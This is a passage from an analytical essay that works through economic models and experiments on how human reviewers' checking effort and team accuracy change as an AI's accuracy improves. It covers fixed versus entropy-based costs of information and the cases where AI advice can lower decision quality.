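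That argument is sound if $C$ is smaller than both the share of good candidates and the share of bad ones. Otherwise the first extreme fails. If 5% of candidates are good and effort costs 0.1, a recruiter with a useless AI rejects everyone unseen and is right 95% of the time. The theorem survives, since it only says that accuracy *can* fall. (One line of the proof also gives her accuracy as $P$ where $P$ is below $C$. It should be $1 - P$, because she rejects those candidates, but nothing depends on the slip.)

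Dell'Acqua also says that accuracy is U-shaped in the AI's precision, with a single low point, but the proof shows only that accuracy is perfect at both extremes and lower somewhere between them, which allows for several dips. If effort costs 0.4 and 40.1% of candidates are good, accuracy falls from 100% to 81.5% as the AI improves, recovers to 82.3%, slips to 81.9% and then climbs back to 100%. The recruiter stops examining low-scoring candidates almost at once, because she already thought most candidates were bad, and stops examining high-scoring ones much later. These values are contrived and the second dip is tiny, but the example shows that accuracy isn't always U-shaped.

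When half the candidates are good, there is a simple formula. She rejects without looking whenever the score is below a cutoff $s_0$, and hires without looking whenever it is above $1 - s_0$, where

$$\frac{s_0}{1 - s_0} = \left(\frac{C}{1 - C}\right)^{1/(m-1)}.$$

A good candidate scores below $s_0$ with probability $s_0^m$, and a bad one scores above $1 - s_0$ equally often, so team error is $s_0^m$. With $C = 0.1$, accuracy does follow a U:

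| Precision $m$ | AI accuracy | Candidates she examines | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 10% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 1% | 99.9% |

Although her effort is all-or-nothing, team accuracy changes gradually, because candidates cross her threshold a few at a time.

The decline is also small. Raising AI accuracy from 75% to 85%, the two levels Dell'Acqua later used in his experiment, lowers team accuracy only from 99.0% to 98.4%. At a higher effort cost of $C = 0.3$, team accuracy reaches its low point at an AI accuracy of about 75%, so the same change raises it from 91.0% to 92.9%. The model alone therefore doesn't predict that the more accurate of two given AIs will lead to lower team accuracy.

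The result also depends heavily on the assumption that effort gives perfect knowledge. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is unrealistic and says that without it the U would become a J, starting lower than it ends. He is right about the shape, but the decline also shrinks. Suppose $C$ is 0.1 again and that examining a candidate gives the right answer nine times in ten, whatever the AI's score was. The recruiter now examines only candidates on whom the AI has more than a 20% chance of being wrong, because her own verdict has a 10% chance of error and examining must lower the chance of error by more than $C$ to be worth the effort. Team accuracy starts at 90%, never falls below 89.5%, and rises from 90.0% to 92.7% when the 85% AI replaces the 75% AI. With perfect knowledge, the same replacement lowered team accuracy. Dell'Acqua's second theorem, on recruiters who underrate the AI, also assumes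 that effort gives perfect knowledge.

### Doing the work by hand

In Dell'Acqua's paper, the recruiter always has an AI score. In Huang and colleagues' paper, the worker can also do the task by hand, and this option produces abrupt switches even when detection is concave.

The worker chooses what share of her tasks to hand to the AI and how hard to check the results. Because the tasks are alike, each one she hands over changes her payoff by the same amount, so she hands over either all of them or none. This leaves three regimes: manual work, verified delegation (handing everything over and checking it) and unverified delegation (handing everything over and checking nothing). A tiny change in her skill or in the AI's accuracy can turn the gain from handing over a task from slightly negative to slightly positive, and she then switches from doing every task herself to delegating them all.

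In their numerical example, the AI is right 65% of the time, a worker is right 75% of the time by hand, and her stake in each task is 14 units. For a fairly quick worker, doing a task by hand counts as 1 unit against that stake, and so does checking with full effort. If full effort would catch 41.2% of the AI's errors, she does everything by hand. A colleague with almost the same ability, who would catch 41.9%, hands everything to the AI and checks it with about three quarters of full effort.

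Their accuracy barely differs, however. The colleague is right 74.3% of the time, against 75% for the worker who does the task by hand. A sudden change in behaviour needn't change team error much, because the size of the jump in error depends on the effort saved, and a careful check takes almost as much effort as the task itself.

The large fall comes from the poor checkers mentioned earlier, who go straight from doing the work themselves to delegating it without checking. Someone equally quick who has no skill at checking makes that switch once the AI's accuracy reaches 67.9%. Her own accuracy then falls from 75% to 67.9%. She accepts this loss of 7.1 percentage points because delegating saves her 1 unit of effort on a stake of 14, and $1/14$ is 7.1%. Her accuracy doesn't recover until the AI alone is right 75% of the time.

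Huang and colleagues describe the switches among all three regimes as abrupt, but their argument covers only switches into and out of manual work. A worker moving from verified to unverified delegation already delegates everything, and with concave detection her checking falls smoothly to zero. In the same example, a slower worker, for whom manual work costs 2.5 units, delegates no matter how skilled she is at checking. She does no checking if full effort would catch less than about 26% of errors, and only a little just above that level. A sudden collapse in checking therefore still requires a fixed cost of checking, or detection that improves slowly at first as effort increases.

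The switch to delegation itself becomes gradual if friction grows as a worker hands over more of the work. Huang and colleagues model this friction as a penalty of 0.1 times the square of the share delegated. The quick worker's share then rises steeply, but without a sudden jump, from none to all as the proportion of errors she could catch with full effort increases from 41% to 48%.

Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, models a different kind of threshold, in academic peer review. The AI can write a reviewer's report, and its capability is how convincing that report looks when the reviewer hasn't read the paper. Potential reviewers can decline, accept and do the work, or accept and shirk by submitting the AI's text. Accepting lowers a reviewer's utility by 0.08 and looking diligent raises it by up to 0.25, so shirking becomes worthwhile when capability reaches $0.08/0.25$,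 or 0.32. At that point the share of accepting reviewers who read the paper falls from 100% to 12.5%. The diligent reviewers all keep working, and the share falls entirely because people who used to decline now accept and shirk. Allowing intermediate levels of effort would soften the fall, as Hakobyan notes, but many people who used to decline would still accept.

### Many reviewers with different thresholds

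An organisation rarely depends on one reviewer. Inspection costs, catch rates and stakes differ between reviewers, so their thresholds $C/(dR)$ differ too, and they don't all stop checking at the same time.

Suppose that every inspection is perfect and that reviewers' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and some number $a$. When the AI's error rate is $p$, the reviewers with thresholds below $p$ still inspect, and they make up a share $p/a$ of the total. The others let every error through. Average team error is then

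$$p\left(1 - \frac{p}{a}\right).$$

This is the same curve as for the single reviewer with quadratic effort cost in the earlier worked example. With $a = 0.2$, average team accuracy again reaches its minimum, 95%, when the AI is 90% accurate. The average dips smoothly even though each reviewer's own accuracy drops suddenly.

Aggregate figures therefore can't show whether everyone is checking a little less or some people have stopped altogether. The 22% fall in code reviewers' comments that Yu and colleagues reported could be either. With the 90% AI, gradual reviewers each catch half the errors. In the mixed workforce, half the reviewers catch everything and half catch nothing, so a manager could restore full accuracy by sending the work to those who still inspect, if they have the time.

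Imperfect inspection shrinks the dip in average accuracy, just as imperfect corrections did for the single reviewer. If inspections catch half the errors or fewer, average accuracy never falls, although each reviewer still becomes less accurate when she stops inspecting.

Variety among tasks has a similar effect to variety among people. When Huang and colleagues let tasks range from easy to hard, the worker does some by hand and delegates others, so the boundaries between regimes become less sharp. Some workers still produce worse work than they did without AI.

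The smoothing depends on reviewers deciding separately and having different thresholds. Copies of one AI model with the same instructions share a threshold, as Lijo's reviewers very nearly did, so an improvement in the system they check could make most of them stop checking at once.

People may also copy each other. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people linked in a network and finds that checking collapses across the population when users can see others relying on unchecked AI output. Reducing the effort of checking doesn't fix this, because the social influence remains, but making other people's checking highly visible gets nearly everyone checking again. The simulation holds the AI's quality constant. But if an improvement in the AI led the few reviewers with the highest thresholds to stop checking, and their colleagues noticed, copying could spread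 the change to people who would otherwise have kept checking.

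## When the cost of checking depends on how unsure the reviewer is

In the models so far, a given check takes the reviewer the same effort however reliable the AI is. Reading a CV for 30 seconds is equally demanding whether the AI is right 75% or 99% of the time. Economists who study attention often assume instead that the surer people already are of an answer, the less effort they need to find it. Under that assumption, a better AI makes checking less worthwhile but also easier, and team accuracy on yes-or-no questions never falls.

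### Beliefs, entropy and the price of learning

The economist Christopher Sims introduced *rational inattention* in 2003, a family of models in which a person chooses how much to learn before she acts, and learning more takes more effort. Her *belief* is the probability she gives to each possibility. Checking moves it to a new belief, the *posterior*. A reviewer whose AI is right 75% of the time might start out 75% sure that an answer is right, and end up either 95% sure that it is right or 95% sure that it is wrong. She can't choose how often each happens, because her posteriors must average out to the belief she started with. In this example, she must end up thinking the answer is right in 78% of cases.

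The usual measure of how unsure she is comes from information theory. If she gives one of two answers probability $x$, her *entropy* is

$$H(x) = -x \ln x - (1 - x)\ln(1 - x).$$

It is 0.69 when she thinks both answers equally likely, 0.56 when she is 75% sure, 0.06 when she is 99% sure and zero when she is certain. The cost of learning is then

$$L \times (\text{uncertainty before} - \text{expected uncertainty after}),$$

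where $L$ is the price of one unit of learning. Economists call a cost of this form *posterior-separable*, and they also use it with other measures of uncertainty than entropy. With entropy, finding out the truth for certain costs a reviewer who is 99% sure about a twelfth of what it costs one who has no idea.

### Yes-or-no questions

Suppose that an AI answers yes-or-no questions, that both answers are equally common, and that it gets each right equally often. Before she checks, the reviewer's belief that the AI's answer is right equals the AI's accuracy, $1 - p$. If she checks until she is sure to degree $x$, one way or the other, and then goes with the likelier answer, she is right with probability $x$. With a stake of $R$, her net value is

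$$R\,x - L\,[H(1 - p) - H(x)].$$

AI accuracy appears only in $H(1 - p)$, which she can't change, so the best $x$ is the same whichever AI she has. Setting the slope to zero gives $R = L \ln \frac{x}{1 - x}$, or

$$x = \frac{\exp(R/L)}{1 + \exp(R/L)}.$$

This is team accuracy for as long as she learns anything at all. If the AI alone is more accurate than $x$, she accepts its answers unchecked. With $R/L = 3$, $x$ is 95.3%:

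| AI accuracy | AI errors she catches | Correct answers she spoils | Cost of learning, as a share of her stake | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85% | 1.4% | 12.4% | 95.3% |
| 85% | 72% | 0.6% | 7.7% | 95.3% |
| 90% | 55% | 0.3% | 4.5% | 95.3% |
| 95% | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 95.3% |
| 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

As the AI improves, the reviewer checks its work much less, but the team's accuracy does not fall. The same happens with the recruiter who removes a constant share of the remaining errors each second.

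Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, proved that machine input never lowers accuracy in a model with two states, two actions and entropy costs. Their machine is accurate but assesses only part of the problem. Suppose a candidate is suitable only if she meets two criteria, and the AI judges the first perfectly but can't assess the second. If she fails the first, the recruiter can reject her without checking further. If she meets it, she is more likely to be suitable than before, but the recruiter may still want to check the second.

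Some kinds of error can still become more common. Suppose that 30% of candidates are suitable, that half meet the first criterion, and that $R/L$ is again 3. By the formulas of Boyacı and colleagues, the AI raises the share of all candidates whom the recruiter wrongly accepts from 1.3% to 1.4%, because candidates who pass its check look better to her. But the share she wrongly rejects falls from 3.4% to 0.9%, so total errors fall by about half. The accuracy result also holds if the AI makes mistakes, or if the recruiter distrusts it and moves her belief only part of the way towards its advice.

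### The convexity test

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) extends this result to every problem with two possible states and a posterior-separable cost, whatever the payoffs, the number of actions or the measure of uncertainty. The proof relies on a test that applies to problems of any size.

Let $G(p)$ be the gross value the reviewer gets when she starts with belief $p$, learns as much as is best for her, and then acts. Suppose an AI's advice moves her belief from 75% to either 60% or 90%, with equal probability. Gross value is then the average of $G(60\%)$ and $G(90\%)$ with the advice, and $G(75\%)$ without it.

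If $G$ is convex, a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph, so the average can't be lower than the value in the middle. If $G$ isn't convex, there are two beliefs for which the line does run below the graph, and an AI whose advice leads to exactly those beliefs makes the final decision worse on average. *Advice can therefore never lower gross value, from any starting belief, if and only if $G$ is convex.*

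Chen and colleagues compare having advice with having none, but the test also applies to replacing one AI with a better one, if the better one's advice contains all the information in the worse one's. On the yes-or-no questions above, randomly flipping one in seven of the 85% AI's answers would turn it into the 75% AI. The better AI's advice therefore contains all the information in the worse AI's and more, and with a convex $G$ the extra information can't do harm. Two AIs that tend to get different kinds of questions wrong can't be compared this way, and the more accurate one might still be worse to work with.

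With two states, a belief is a single number and $G$ is a curve. If the reviewer acts at once, without learning, each action's expected payoff is a straight line in the belief, and she picks the action whose line is highest. The value of acting at once is therefore a convex curve, V-shaped in the yes-or-no example. Where she does learn, she ends up at one of two fixed posteriors, so $G$ follows the chord between the points on the curve at those posteriors. $G$ is still convex, because replacing part of a convex curve with a chord leaves it convex. In the example, the chord replaces the bottom of the V with a flat segment at 95.3%.

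### Three or more possibilities

With three states, beliefs fill a triangle instead of a line, and the guarantee fails. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a clinician decides whether to treat. Treatment helps mild cases a little and severe cases a lot, but harms patients with a contraindication. They measure uncertainty by entropy and set the cost of learning at 1 per unit. The AI identifies every severe case and raises no false alarms.

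| Patient | Share of patients | Value of treating | Treated without the AI | Treated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | +1 | 44% | 0% |
| Contraindicated | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Severe | 10% | +3 | 86% | 100% |

Without the AI, the clinician learns a fair amount about each patient and reaches a gross value of 0.364 per patient. With it, she treats the patients it flags, sends the rest away and learns nothing more. Gross value falls by 17.6%, to 0.300. The AI adds 0.043 by finding severe cases she missed without it, and she avoids 0.026 of harm from treating the wrong patients. But she loses 0.133 on mild cases that now go untreated. The share of patients for whom she makes the right decision falls from 81% to 70%.

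She stops checking because the AI now flags the severe cases. The chance of finding one had made learning worthwhile, and she found many mild cases along the way. Among unflagged patients, a third are mild and two thirds contraindicated, and she should treat only if she is more than 75% sure that the case is mild. Becoming that sure costs more than treating a mild case is worth on average. Chen and colleagues call this concentrated shutdown. She herself is better off, since she saves 0.244 in learning costs and her net value rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

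A weaker AI does less harm here. Gross value is 0.347 if the AI flags only half of the severe cases, still without false alarms, and 0.310 if it flags 90% of them. It is lowest, at 0.291, when the AI flags 97% and the clinician stops looking at the unflagged patients. It then rises slightly, to 0.300, as the AI improves further. Almost every improvement in the AI therefore lowers the quality of treatment, even though the clinician can choose any amount of learning and no check has a fixed cost.

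Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some advice is harmful, they can construct a series of increasingly informative AIs along which gross value first falls and then rises. The first AIs in the series give the harmful advice in a growing share of cases and give no advice in the others. The later ones instead reveal the whole truth in a growing share of cases. In the treatment example, gross value returns to its original level once the AI reveals the truth about 21% of patients. In another of their examples, which has a safe middle option, gross value falls from 5.36 to 4.42 and then rises to 5.72. The harmful advice in that example often leaves the reviewer just sure enough to take the safe option without learning much more.

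The series shows that a decline is possible, but real AI systems don't improve by giving the correct answer more often and no answer otherwise. The version in which the share of flagged cases rises is closer to how a diagnostic tool improves, but there the decline depends on particular payoffs.

An AI can also do harm by leading the reviewer to learn about the wrong things. In a second example, a triage nurse sorts patients into three serious categories and a routine one. A correct label is worth 30 for a serious case and 5 for a routine one, and a unit of learning costs 100. Routine cases make up 62% of the total. Without an AI, the nurse never uses the routine label and puts all her effort into telling the serious categories apart. With the AI, she receives a prediction for 80% of patients that the case is 70% likely to be routine. She labels most of those patients routine and puts less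 effort into telling apart the serious cases among them. Gross value falls from 4.594 to 4.567.

Chen and colleagues call this attention dilution, and give an exact condition for it. Let $s$ be the reward for a correct serious label divided by the unit cost of learning, $r$ the same ratio for the routine label, and $n$ the number of serious categories. At the point where the reviewer begins to use the routine label, $G$ bends the wrong way if

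$$\frac{r e^r}{e^r - 1} < \frac{n s e^s}{(e^s - 1)(e^s - 1 + n)}.$$

The left side is always above 1, and the right side is below 1 if there are only one or two serious categories. This kind of dilution therefore needs at least three serious categories, and at least four categories in all. In the triage example, the left side is 1.025 and the right side is 1.037.

This mechanism looks much weaker than concentrated shutdown. The loss is 0.6%, compared with 17.6% in the treatment example. With three serious categories, a loss can occur only if $s$ is below about 1.04, and a reviewer with so little at stake would correctly answer a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers only 74% of the time. The limit on $s$ is looser when there are more than three serious categories. The share of patients the nurse labels correctly also rises in this example, from 15% without the AI to 55% with it.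 Gross value falls because the additional correct labels are on routine cases.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with entropy costs, advice can't lower gross value if all correct labels are worth the same, however many categories there are. So in this model, a reviewer who sorts cases into categories and cares only about the share she gets right never becomes less accurate with a better AI. Advice can lower gross value only if some mistakes matter more than others, or if one action suits several states, as treatment did.

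Advice that is easier to understand can also make things worse. In Chen and colleagues' model, the reviewer can put effort into interpreting the AI's output before she investigates further. In a three-state example, she reaches a gross value of 3.71 without AI, but only 3.47 if understanding the AI takes no effort. As interpretation takes more effort, gross value first falls to 3.45, because she learns less from the advice but still enough to discourage her from investigating. Once interpretation takes enough effort, she ignores the AI and gross value returns to 3.71.

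### Why fixed costs give a different answer

A recruiter in Dell'Acqua's model also faces two states, a good candidate or a bad one, yet her accuracy can fall. The theorem doesn't apply to his model because learning the truth takes her the same effort however sure she already is.

Suppose a complete check costs 8% of her stake. She checks whenever her chance of being wrong is above 8% and is then always right, so $G$ is 100% for those beliefs. When she is 92% sure, she stops checking, and $G$ drops to 92% before rising again as she becomes more sure. This drop means $G$ isn't convex. If she is 85% sure, she checks and is right. If advice moves her to 75% or 95% with equal probability, she checks in the first case but not in the second, and her average accuracy falls from 100% to 97.5%.

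A decline doesn't need a cliff, however. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, worked out what a cost must look like if repeating an independent check always costs as much as doing it the first time, and if a check that works half the time costs half as much. It turns out to depend on how strongly the evidence separates the possibilities, and not on what the person believed beforehand. For a reviewer who misses a share $m$ of the AI's errors and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of its correct answers, and for whom the two possibilities are equally hard to establish, the cost is

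$$K\,(1 - m - f)\,\ln\frac{(1 - m)(1 - f)}{m f},$$

where $K$ sets the overall price. This cost has no fixed part, and rises smoothly with the quality of the check. The table compares it with the other two on yes-or-no questions. $K$ is set at 1.92% of her stake, so that with an AI that only guesses she is as accurate as under entropy costs.

| AI accuracy | Team accuracy, entropy cost | Team accuracy, Pomatto and colleagues' cost | Team accuracy, complete check at a fixed cost |
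|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 100% |
| 75% | 95.3% | 94.8% | 100% |
| 85% | 95.3% | 93.7% | 100% |
| 90% | 95.3% | 91.6% | 100% |
| 95% | 95.3% | 95.0% | 95% |
| 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In the third column, team accuracy falls by about four and a half points, to a low of 90.8% when the reviewer stops checking. As the AI improves, she benefits less from a check, but its cost stays the same. Under entropy costs, the cost also falls, by just enough to keep accuracy level. The two-state team is therefore protected because checking costs less when the reviewer is nearly sure. Without that reduction, accuracy may fall, but as in the earlier models, that depends on the shapes of the curves.

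Being less unsure may not reduce a real reviewer's work. A 30-page file takes as long to read when its author is reliable as when he is careless. Entropy can be understood as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to settle a case, if one well-chosen question may cover many cases at once. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, about eight questions are enough for a hundred outputs, on average. But a reviewer usually can't answer a question like "Is there an error anywhere in these fifty?" without going through all fifty, which saves no effort. Saving effort this way is more realistic when an automatic test can clear a whole batch.

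Pomatto and colleagues draw a related distinction between processing information and producing it. Rational inattention models the cost of processing, as when someone reads a newspaper, while their own model covers the cost of producing, as when journalists find out what to print. Rational inattention usually measures cost by entropy. If a coin lands on one side 80% of the time, and either side is equally likely to be the favoured one, entropy makes watching infinitely many flips cost only 3.6 times as much as watching one. It also assigns the same cost to finding out whether a country's income per person is above $50,000 as to finding out whether it is an even number of dollars. That is reasonable for someone reading a printed figure, but absurd for the statisticians who have to measure it.

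Reviewers both process and produce information. Comparing a number in a draft with the source printed beside it is mostly processing. Rerunning an analysis or phoning a former employer produces information, and the discount is hard to justify for that kind of check. Pomatto and colleagues add that their assumption of constant costs may fail where fixed costs are large, as they are for many of these checks.

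Advice can even raise the cost of checking. The earlier argument that a better AI can't make a rational reviewer worse off by her own standards relied on her being able to keep checking as before at the same cost. With posterior-separable costs, the same check may cost a different amount after the advice. Under entropy costs, it never costs more on average, and Chen and colleagues prove that advice then never lowers her net value.

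With another common measure of uncertainty, one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, they find a version of the treatment problem in which advice cuts gross value from 1.113 to 0.863 and net value from 0.629 to 0.496. The check the clinician would have chosen without advice costs 0.48 before the advice and 0.66 on average after it. Ordinary medical tests don't get more expensive because the doctor has learned something, so this looks like a flaw in the formula rather than a danger of AI.

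*Experimental Cost of Information* (Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2022) shows that in many cases of interest, no costs assigned to the checks themselves could produce a cost based on posteriors. *Posterior Separable Cost of Information* (Denti, 2022) notes that the literature on rational inattention almost always assumes such costs, and derives conditions for testing the assumption against people's choices. In experimental data, the assumption is convincing in some situations and not in others.

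### Which costs fit people's behaviour

The most relevant experiments are in Dean and Neligh's *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2018). Their subjects, students in New York, saw a screen with 100 red and blue balls and had to judge which of two possible mixtures it showed. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be right every time, but few people were.

In one experiment, 52 subjects had to tell 49 red balls from 51, for rewards of 5 to 95 points. Each point added one percentage point to their chance of winning $40. Accuracy rose only from 67% to 75%. Under entropy costs, a person who is right 67% of the time for 5 points should be right more than 99% of the time for 40 points. Individual subjects show the same pattern, which matters because averages over different people can mislead. In 221 comparisons between two reward levels, Dean and Neligh found 66 in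 which a subject's accuracy rose significantly too slowly for entropy costs and 8 in which it rose too fast. *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, by Caplin and Dean, had reported the same slow rise in accuracy in an earlier experiment.

Entropy costs also imply that all distinctions are equally hard, but in a further experiment with 23 subjects, each ball of the more common colour beyond 50 raised the chance of a right answer by about three percentage points.

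These results count against entropy more than against posterior-separable costs in general. The behaviour of 81% of the 52 subjects was consistent with some cost of attention. The best-fitting models combined a notion of distance between states with either a more flexible measure of uncertainty or a cost that rises non-linearly with the amount learned. Chen and colleagues' guarantee for two states would still hold with the more flexible measure, which keeps the cost posterior-separable, but the non-linear cost is not posterior-separable. The guarantee for sorting cases into equally important categories is less secure because its proof uses entropy.

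Fixed costs may matter for some people. Dean and Neligh describe a few subjects as having high fixed costs and low marginal costs, because they barely tried for small rewards and did well for large ones. Dewan and Neligh (2019) varied rewards in finer steps. If costs are continuous and convex, performance should never jump as the reward rises. Most of their subjects did better for higher rewards, but the evidence on continuity and convexity was mixed.

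The closest of these experiments to working with an AI changed what people knew in advance. Dean and Neligh told 54 subjects how likely each of two mixtures was, 47 red balls or 53, and paid $10 for a right answer. The likelier mixture had a probability of 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%, much as an AI of known accuracy might suggest an answer. Their figures for each mixture give the overall accuracy:

| Probability of the likelier mixture | Correct when it was the likelier one | Correct when it was the other one | Overall accuracy |
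|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 71% | 74% |
| 60% | 88% | 62% | 78% |
| 75% | 90% | 60% | 82% |
| 85% | 91% | 49% | 85% |

As the less likely mixture became rarer, people recognised it less often, but their overall accuracy rose. At 85%, subjects would have done just as well on average by always choosing the likelier mixture without looking at the screen.

A posterior-separable cost predicts rising accuracy in a varied group because each person's accuracy stays at her own level until the starting probability exceeds it. Among subjects who should have kept learning, the posteriors were also about as stable as the theory requires. Only one of six comparisons showed a significant difference even at the 10% level, but some comparisons included as few as eight people.

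The prediction about stopping was much less accurate. Of the subjects whose accuracy in the 50% condition implied that they should stop learning and always choose the more likely mixture, only 27% to 35% did so. The others still chose the rarer mixture at least occasionally over 50 rounds. If reviewers behave the same way, some will keep checking an AI that is too accurate to be worth checking. The experiment can't show whether they would also keep opening 30-page files, because all the balls were on one screen and a quick glance took almost no effort.

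## Does effort first rise and then fall?

In the basic model, effort only falls as the AI improves. The reviewer always has an AI output in front of her, and a better AI makes that output less likely to contain an error. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* has a matching result for people who work alongside an AI. If they are all equally good at judging its output, their expected effort never rises with the AI's quality.

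Effort can rise at first if the starting point is no AI, or an AI too weak to be useful. The reviewer may check nothing at that point, either because she has no AI work to check or because she is already fairly sure of the answer. A somewhat better AI gives her a reason to start checking.

### A rare condition

Suppose a condition affects 5% of cases, and a reviewer must decide whether each case has it. A full inspection always reveals the truth, but the effort is 15% as bad for her as a wrong decision. If she doesn't inspect, she goes with the likelier answer. Inspecting is therefore worthwhile only when the probability of the condition is between 15% and 85%. Without an AI, that probability is 5% for every case, so she inspects nothing, declares every case clear and is right 95% of the time. She is like the recruiter in Dell'Acqua's model who rejects everyone without evaluating them because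 good candidates are scarce.

Now an AI flags the cases in which it detects the condition. It has the same accuracy, $a$, on cases with the condition and cases without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged case has the condition is

$$\frac{0.05\,a}{0.05\,a + 0.95\,(1 - a)}.$$

This passes 15% when the AI is 77.0% accurate and 85% when it is 99.1% accurate. Unflagged cases are even less likely than before to have the condition, so she never inspects them.

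| AI accuracy | Chance that a flagged case has the condition | Share of all cases inspected | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0% | 95% |
| 75% | 13.6% | 0% | 95% |
| 78% | 15.7% | 24.8% | 98.9% |
| 90% | 32.1% | 14.0% | 99.5% |
| 95% | 50.0% | 9.5% | 99.75% |
| 99% | 83.9% | 5.9% | 99.95% |
| 99.5% | 91.3% | 0% | 99.5% |

The share of cases she inspects jumps from zero to about 26% once the flags become worth following up. It then declines to about 6%, because a better AI raises fewer false alarms. When she starts to accept the flags unchecked, the share drops to zero and team accuracy falls from about 99.95% to about 99.1%. While she inspected the flagged cases, the team's only errors were conditions the AI had missed, which are one twentieth of the AI's errors. The AI's error rate must therefore fall twentyfold before the team is as accurate as it was just before she stopped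 inspecting.

At 78% accuracy, the AI on its own is far less accurate than a reviewer who ignores it and declares every case clear. But it still helps her a lot by narrowing the search to a quarter of the cases.

Advice makes her work harder on these cases even though it makes her surer on average. She put no effort into them without advice, so she has none to cut when advice makes her surer, but she adds some when it makes her less sure.

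Whether effort rises at all depends on how common the condition is. In this example, effort rises first whenever the condition affects fewer than 15% of cases, where 15% is the cost of an inspection as a share of her stake. If the condition affected 30% of cases, she would inspect every case without an AI, and the share inspected would only fall as the AI became more accurate. It would drop from 100% to about 42% when she stopped looking at unflagged cases, then decline gradually to 33%, and finally drop to zero. If the condition affected 1% of cases, effort would rise much later, at an AI accuracy of 94.6%, and she would never inspect more than 6.3% of cases.

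A laboratory experiment without any AI supports the idea that people who already lean towards one answer need a reason to look for more information. In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* (Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues, 2023), 156 undergraduates guessed whether a jar was mostly red or mostly blue. Each ball drawn matched the jar's colour 60% of the time. Everyone saw four balls for free and could buy up to five more. Someone who has seen three red balls and one blue one gains nothing by buying one or two, because even two blue balls would only produce a tie. But if she has seen two red balls and knows two more free ones are coming, a single purchased ball might decide which colour ends up ahead.

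The subjects broadly behaved that way. The promise of free information later made them buy more when they leaned towards one colour and less when they had no leaning. By analogy, a reviewer who knows she will see the AI's opinion only after examining the case herself might look harder than one who sees it first. In the model, though, the extra purchases don't make decisions more accurate than they would be if all the free balls came first.

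### More effort with an accurate machine

In the rare-condition example, the decision-maker either inspects fully or not at all. Boyacı and colleagues show that effort can also rise when the decision-maker can choose any amount of learning and the entropy formula determines how much effort that learning takes.

In the earlier recruiter example, 30% of candidates are suitable, and the machine rules out half of all candidates by judging one of the two criteria. Of those who pass, 60% are suitable, so the recruiter is less sure whether a given one is suitable than she was for candidates in general, of whom 70% were unsuitable. She has half as many candidates to examine, but each one takes more work.

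Let $g$ be the share of suitable candidates, $g_+$ the share among those who pass, and $s$ the share who pass. As before, she learns until she is sure to degree $x$. If she would do some learning either way, she removes $H(g) - H(x)$ of uncertainty per candidate without the machine and $s\,[H(g_+) - H(x)]$ with it. The machine therefore raises her effort when

$$H(x) > \frac{H(g) - s\,H(g_+)}{1 - s}.$$

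The left side is larger when she settles for being less sure, which she does when learning is hard relative to her stake. In this example the right side is 0.549, so her effort rises if she would stop learning while less than about 76% sure.

| How sure she gets before she stops | Learning cost without the machine, as a share of her stake | Learning cost with it | Accuracy without the machine | Accuracy with it |
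|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95.3% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 95.3% | 97.6% |
| 73.1% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 73.1% | 86.6% |
| 66.8% | 0% (rejects all unseen) | 2.7% | 70.0% | 83.4% |
| 57.4% | 0% (rejects all unseen) | 0% (accepts all who pass) | 70.0% | 80.0% |

Boyacı and colleagues summarise this as effort rising when the person is most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking. In the last row, however, learning is so difficult that she doesn't examine anyone, with or without the machine.

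The starting belief matters as much as the constraint. If more than 40% of candidates were suitable to begin with, learning that one had passed would make the recruiter surer than before, and the machine could only reduce her effort. When a condition is rare, effort can rise even if the reviewer is not very constrained. Suppose 2% of cases have a condition, and a positive finding from the machine raises the probability to 10%. The reviewer's effort then rises if the certainty she requires before stopping is between 90% and 99.3%, as it is for most conscientious reviewers.

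The electronic companion to the paper extends the result to a machine that makes mistakes. A negative finding from a perfect machine leaves her nothing to check, so only a positive one can increase her effort. With an imperfect machine, either finding can increase her effort. For example, if she was nearly certain that a candidate was good, a negative finding may lead her to examine it.

The same formulas also apply to the condition that affects 5% of cases. Suppose learning has an entropy cost, set so that she stops when she is 85% sure. She then examines flagged cases over the same range of AI accuracy, from 77.0% to 99.1%, but the jumps disappear. Her total effort rises from zero to a peak at an AI accuracy of about 92%, then falls back to zero. Team accuracy stays at 95% until she begins to examine flagged cases, then rises steadily. A rise and fall in effort therefore does not by itself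 mean that team accuracy will fall. The fixed cost of inspecting caused the drop at the end of the earlier table.

### Checking starts when the AI gets the work

A worker has no AI output to check until the AI is good enough to be given the task. She therefore starts checking only when she starts to delegate, as in the regimes Huang and colleagues describe, and stops when she trusts the AI enough to accept its output without checking.

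Their formulas can be used to estimate the size of this effect. The quick worker in their numerical example is right 75% of the time by hand. If a full check would catch 41.5% of the AI's errors, she does everything herself until the AI is about 65% accurate. She then hands all the work to the AI and checks it with about three quarters of full effort. Her checking falls to 42% of full effort when the AI is 75% accurate, and she stops checking when it is more than 85% accurate.

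Her total work still falls as the AI becomes more accurate. If doing a task by hand counts as 1, checking the 65% AI and redoing the tasks in which she finds errors comes to 0.88 per task. With the 75% AI, it comes to 0.48. Only her checking effort rises, and it replaces a larger amount of manual work.

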